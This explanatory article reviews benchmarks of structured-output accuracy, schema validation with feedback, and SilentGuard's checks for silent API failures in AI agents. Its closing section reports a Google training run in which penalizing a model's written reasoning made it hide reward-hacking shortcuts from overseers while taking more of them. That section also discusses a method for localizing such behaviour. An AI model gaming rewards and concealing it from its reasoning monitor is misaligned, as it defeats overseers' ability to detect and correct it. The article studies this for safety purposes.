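*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often valid outputs contain the right values. It tested 21 models on 5,000 questions about text passages, 209 about scanned documents and 115 about meetings. The models received the documents and meetings as text, so the test didn't depend on their ability to read images or understand speech.

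For most models, the share of outputs that fit the schema was 15 to 25 percentage points higher than the share of values that were correct. On the text passages, 99.9% of GPT-5.4's outputs fit the schema, but only 48.6% had every value right. On the meetings, no model got more than 23.7% of the values right. In one case, the transcript gave a product's target age as 15 to 35 years, and a model recorded "25 to 35".

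The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat. It requires an exact match, so "United States" earns nothing where the answer key has "American", and a correct list in a different order can lose credit. When shared words earned partial credit, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9% over all the material, compared with 79.8% for exact matches. Even by that measure, the model was much better at following the schema than at filling it in correctly.

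Singh and colleagues tested whether enforcement closes the gap by keeping the schema in the prompt and turning on the provider's enforcement for three models on the meeting questions. The last two columns show the share of correct values divided by the share of valid outputs, which is roughly the accuracy within valid outputs because invalid ones scored zero.

| | Valid: prompt only | Valid: enforced | Values correct: prompt only | Values correct: enforced | Correct within valid: prompt only | Correct within valid: enforced |
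|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% | 28% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 21% | 21% |

Accuracy within valid outputs hardly changed, so nearly all of the small change in correct values came from the change in how many outputs were valid, as the arithmetic for exact conditioning predicts. Truncation may partly explain the odd drop in valid outputs from GPT-5.4, because the benchmark stopped every answer at 2,048 tokens and a mask can't complete an object that the limit cuts short. The test covered only three models and 115 questions, so it is better evidence that enforcement doesn't fix wrong values than of the exact size of enforcement's effect.

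### Checking the output and asking again

Developers can avoid some of these problems by letting the model write freely, checking the result against the schema, and sending any errors back to the model for another attempt. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* compared this approach with constrained decoding on 9,558 schemas from real software. Validation with feedback covered 95% of them, while popular constrained-decoding tools covered as few as 50%. The feedback usually added one to three seconds per schema.

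Part of the gap arises because masking tools use context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets but not every relation between distant parts of a text. For example, a schema might require all the items in a long list to be different. A program can easily check this rule once the list is finished, but the rule is hard to turn into a list of legal tokens at each step. The paper also attributes part of the gap to tokens that don't line up with the grammar's symbols and to grammars that need too many states.

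The 50% figure is for the worst of the tools, so it doesn't show how masking typically performs. The paper also notes that models may be especially good at JSON Schema because they have seen so much of it in training. Feedback could work less well for an obscure format, where masking can help most.

Validation with feedback is probably the better default for a developer who has a complicated schema and can wait a second or two. But the checker only tests output against the schema, so, like a mask, it would accept the age range of 25 to 35.

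### Withholding a suspect result

Software can also repair the requests that an agent sends. Agents get much of their information from APIs, which are services that answer requests from other programs. If a request contains a filter with the wrong name, many APIs ignore the filter and answer the rest of the request, so the agent gets a plausible answer to a different request from the one it meant to send. Thomson and Schinazi warn about this kind of tolerance in internet protocols.

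*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs for silent failures, including databases of genes, proteins and scientific papers. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and reported success, with counts up to 691 times too large. Of the 14 APIs that could be tested with an oversized request, six clipped it and returned fewer records than the agent had asked for, without reporting an error.

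Their software, SilentGuard, detects ignored filters by running extra queries. Suppose 120 samples in a catalog come from blood, and an agent queries how many of those are frozen. SilentGuard then queries how many aren't, and the two counts should add up to 120. If the API ignores the frozen/not-frozen condition, it returns 120 both times, for a total of 240, so at least one answer must be wrong.

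Dip and colleagues ran their main experiment on a simulated catalog in which they had planted faults. Seven open models had to count the samples that met two or three conditions. The table shows the average results for different responses to a failed check.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
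| Warn the agent and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the number | 1.7% | 84.9% |

A warning alone did little. The agents evidently noticed it, since their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned it, but they usually reported the number anyway. Explicit permission to abstain helped a lot on average, but the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Withholding the number kept the rate below 4% for every model. Three newer OpenAI models gave wrong answers in 70.2% of runs with a fault and no check, and in 0.5% when SilentGuard withheld the number.

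Almost all of this improvement came from abstaining. When a fault was present, the open models answered in 95.8% of runs that the count couldn't be determined, and their rate of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%.

Dip and colleagues also tried repair. When the check failed, the software recounted another way and returned the new number as verified. On the faults it was designed for, this gave a correct answer 57.3% of the time, far more often than withholding did. They then wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the software on 216 counts, without a language model.

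| Response to a failed check | Wrong | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| Withhold | 53 | 41 | 122 |
| Repair | 102 | 79 | 35 |

Both methods missed the same 53 wrong counts, because those faults didn't trigger the check. The other 49 wrong counts from repair were replacements that the software had marked as verified, so a user couldn't tell them from correct ones. For one kind of fault, repair raised the number of wrong counts from 20 to 34.

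The choice between withholding and repair depends partly on how much more harm a wrong answer does than a missing one. If a missing answer has a loss of 1 and a wrong answer a loss of *e*, the total loss in this test is 122 + 53*e* for withholding and 35 + 102*e* for repair. Withholding is better once *e* exceeds about 1.8. That is a low threshold for medical research, but perhaps not for a shop's stock count. Repair also does better when designers know which faults to expect.

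Rejecting a bad request before it goes out can avoid the choice. In tests on nine real APIs, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation that misnamed one filter. Without protection, the agents were wrong 89.8% of the time and right 3.5%. SilentGuard compared each request with the API's published list of parameters and refused any that used an unlisted parameter. Wrong answers fell to 21.3%, and correct answers rose to 69.5%. The agents could recover because they received the error while they could still correct the request.

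None of these percentages estimates how often deployed agents are wrong. Dip and colleagues planted the faults at rates they chose, and they didn't measure most of these kinds of fault in real APIs. The survey of 15 APIs found that ignored filters are common among them, but it didn't measure how often agents misname a filter in ordinary use.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google reported a related problem in training. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, and overseers can read those thoughts for signs of reward hacking, which is earning a high score through a shortcut the developers didn't intend.

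Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, in effect penalizing it for discussing shortcuts openly. By the end of the run, terms related to hacking had become 61% less frequent in that reasoning, and features associated with reward hacking had become 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

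If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. An overseer who searched the reasoning for hacking terms would have seen a large improvement even though the behavior got worse.

The penalty in this incident made some reasoning less rewarding, and training changed what the model wrote. This wasn't projection, because no software replaced the reasoning with an acceptable version. The incident shows that correcting a visible sign of bad behavior during training can make the sign less reliable without stopping the behavior. It isn't evidence of what happens when software edits or hides the reasoning of a finished model. Such an edit could still mislead an overseer, but it wouldn't teach the model to leave things out, because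 the model is no longer being trained.

The report gives stronger evidence of cause than most because Google had a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty. Hacking terms stayed about as frequent throughout that run, which is good evidence that the penalty changed the wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty increased the shortcuts, since models can learn more of them as training continues. This was also one small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so it can't show how often this happens or how large the effect would be in a full training run.

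Penalizing the shortcuts carries a similar risk, because training may favor the ones that the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose letting the model learn from the shortcuts a monitor detects, but confining that learning to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In their experiments, deleting these parameters could also prevent shortcuts that the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. They have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.
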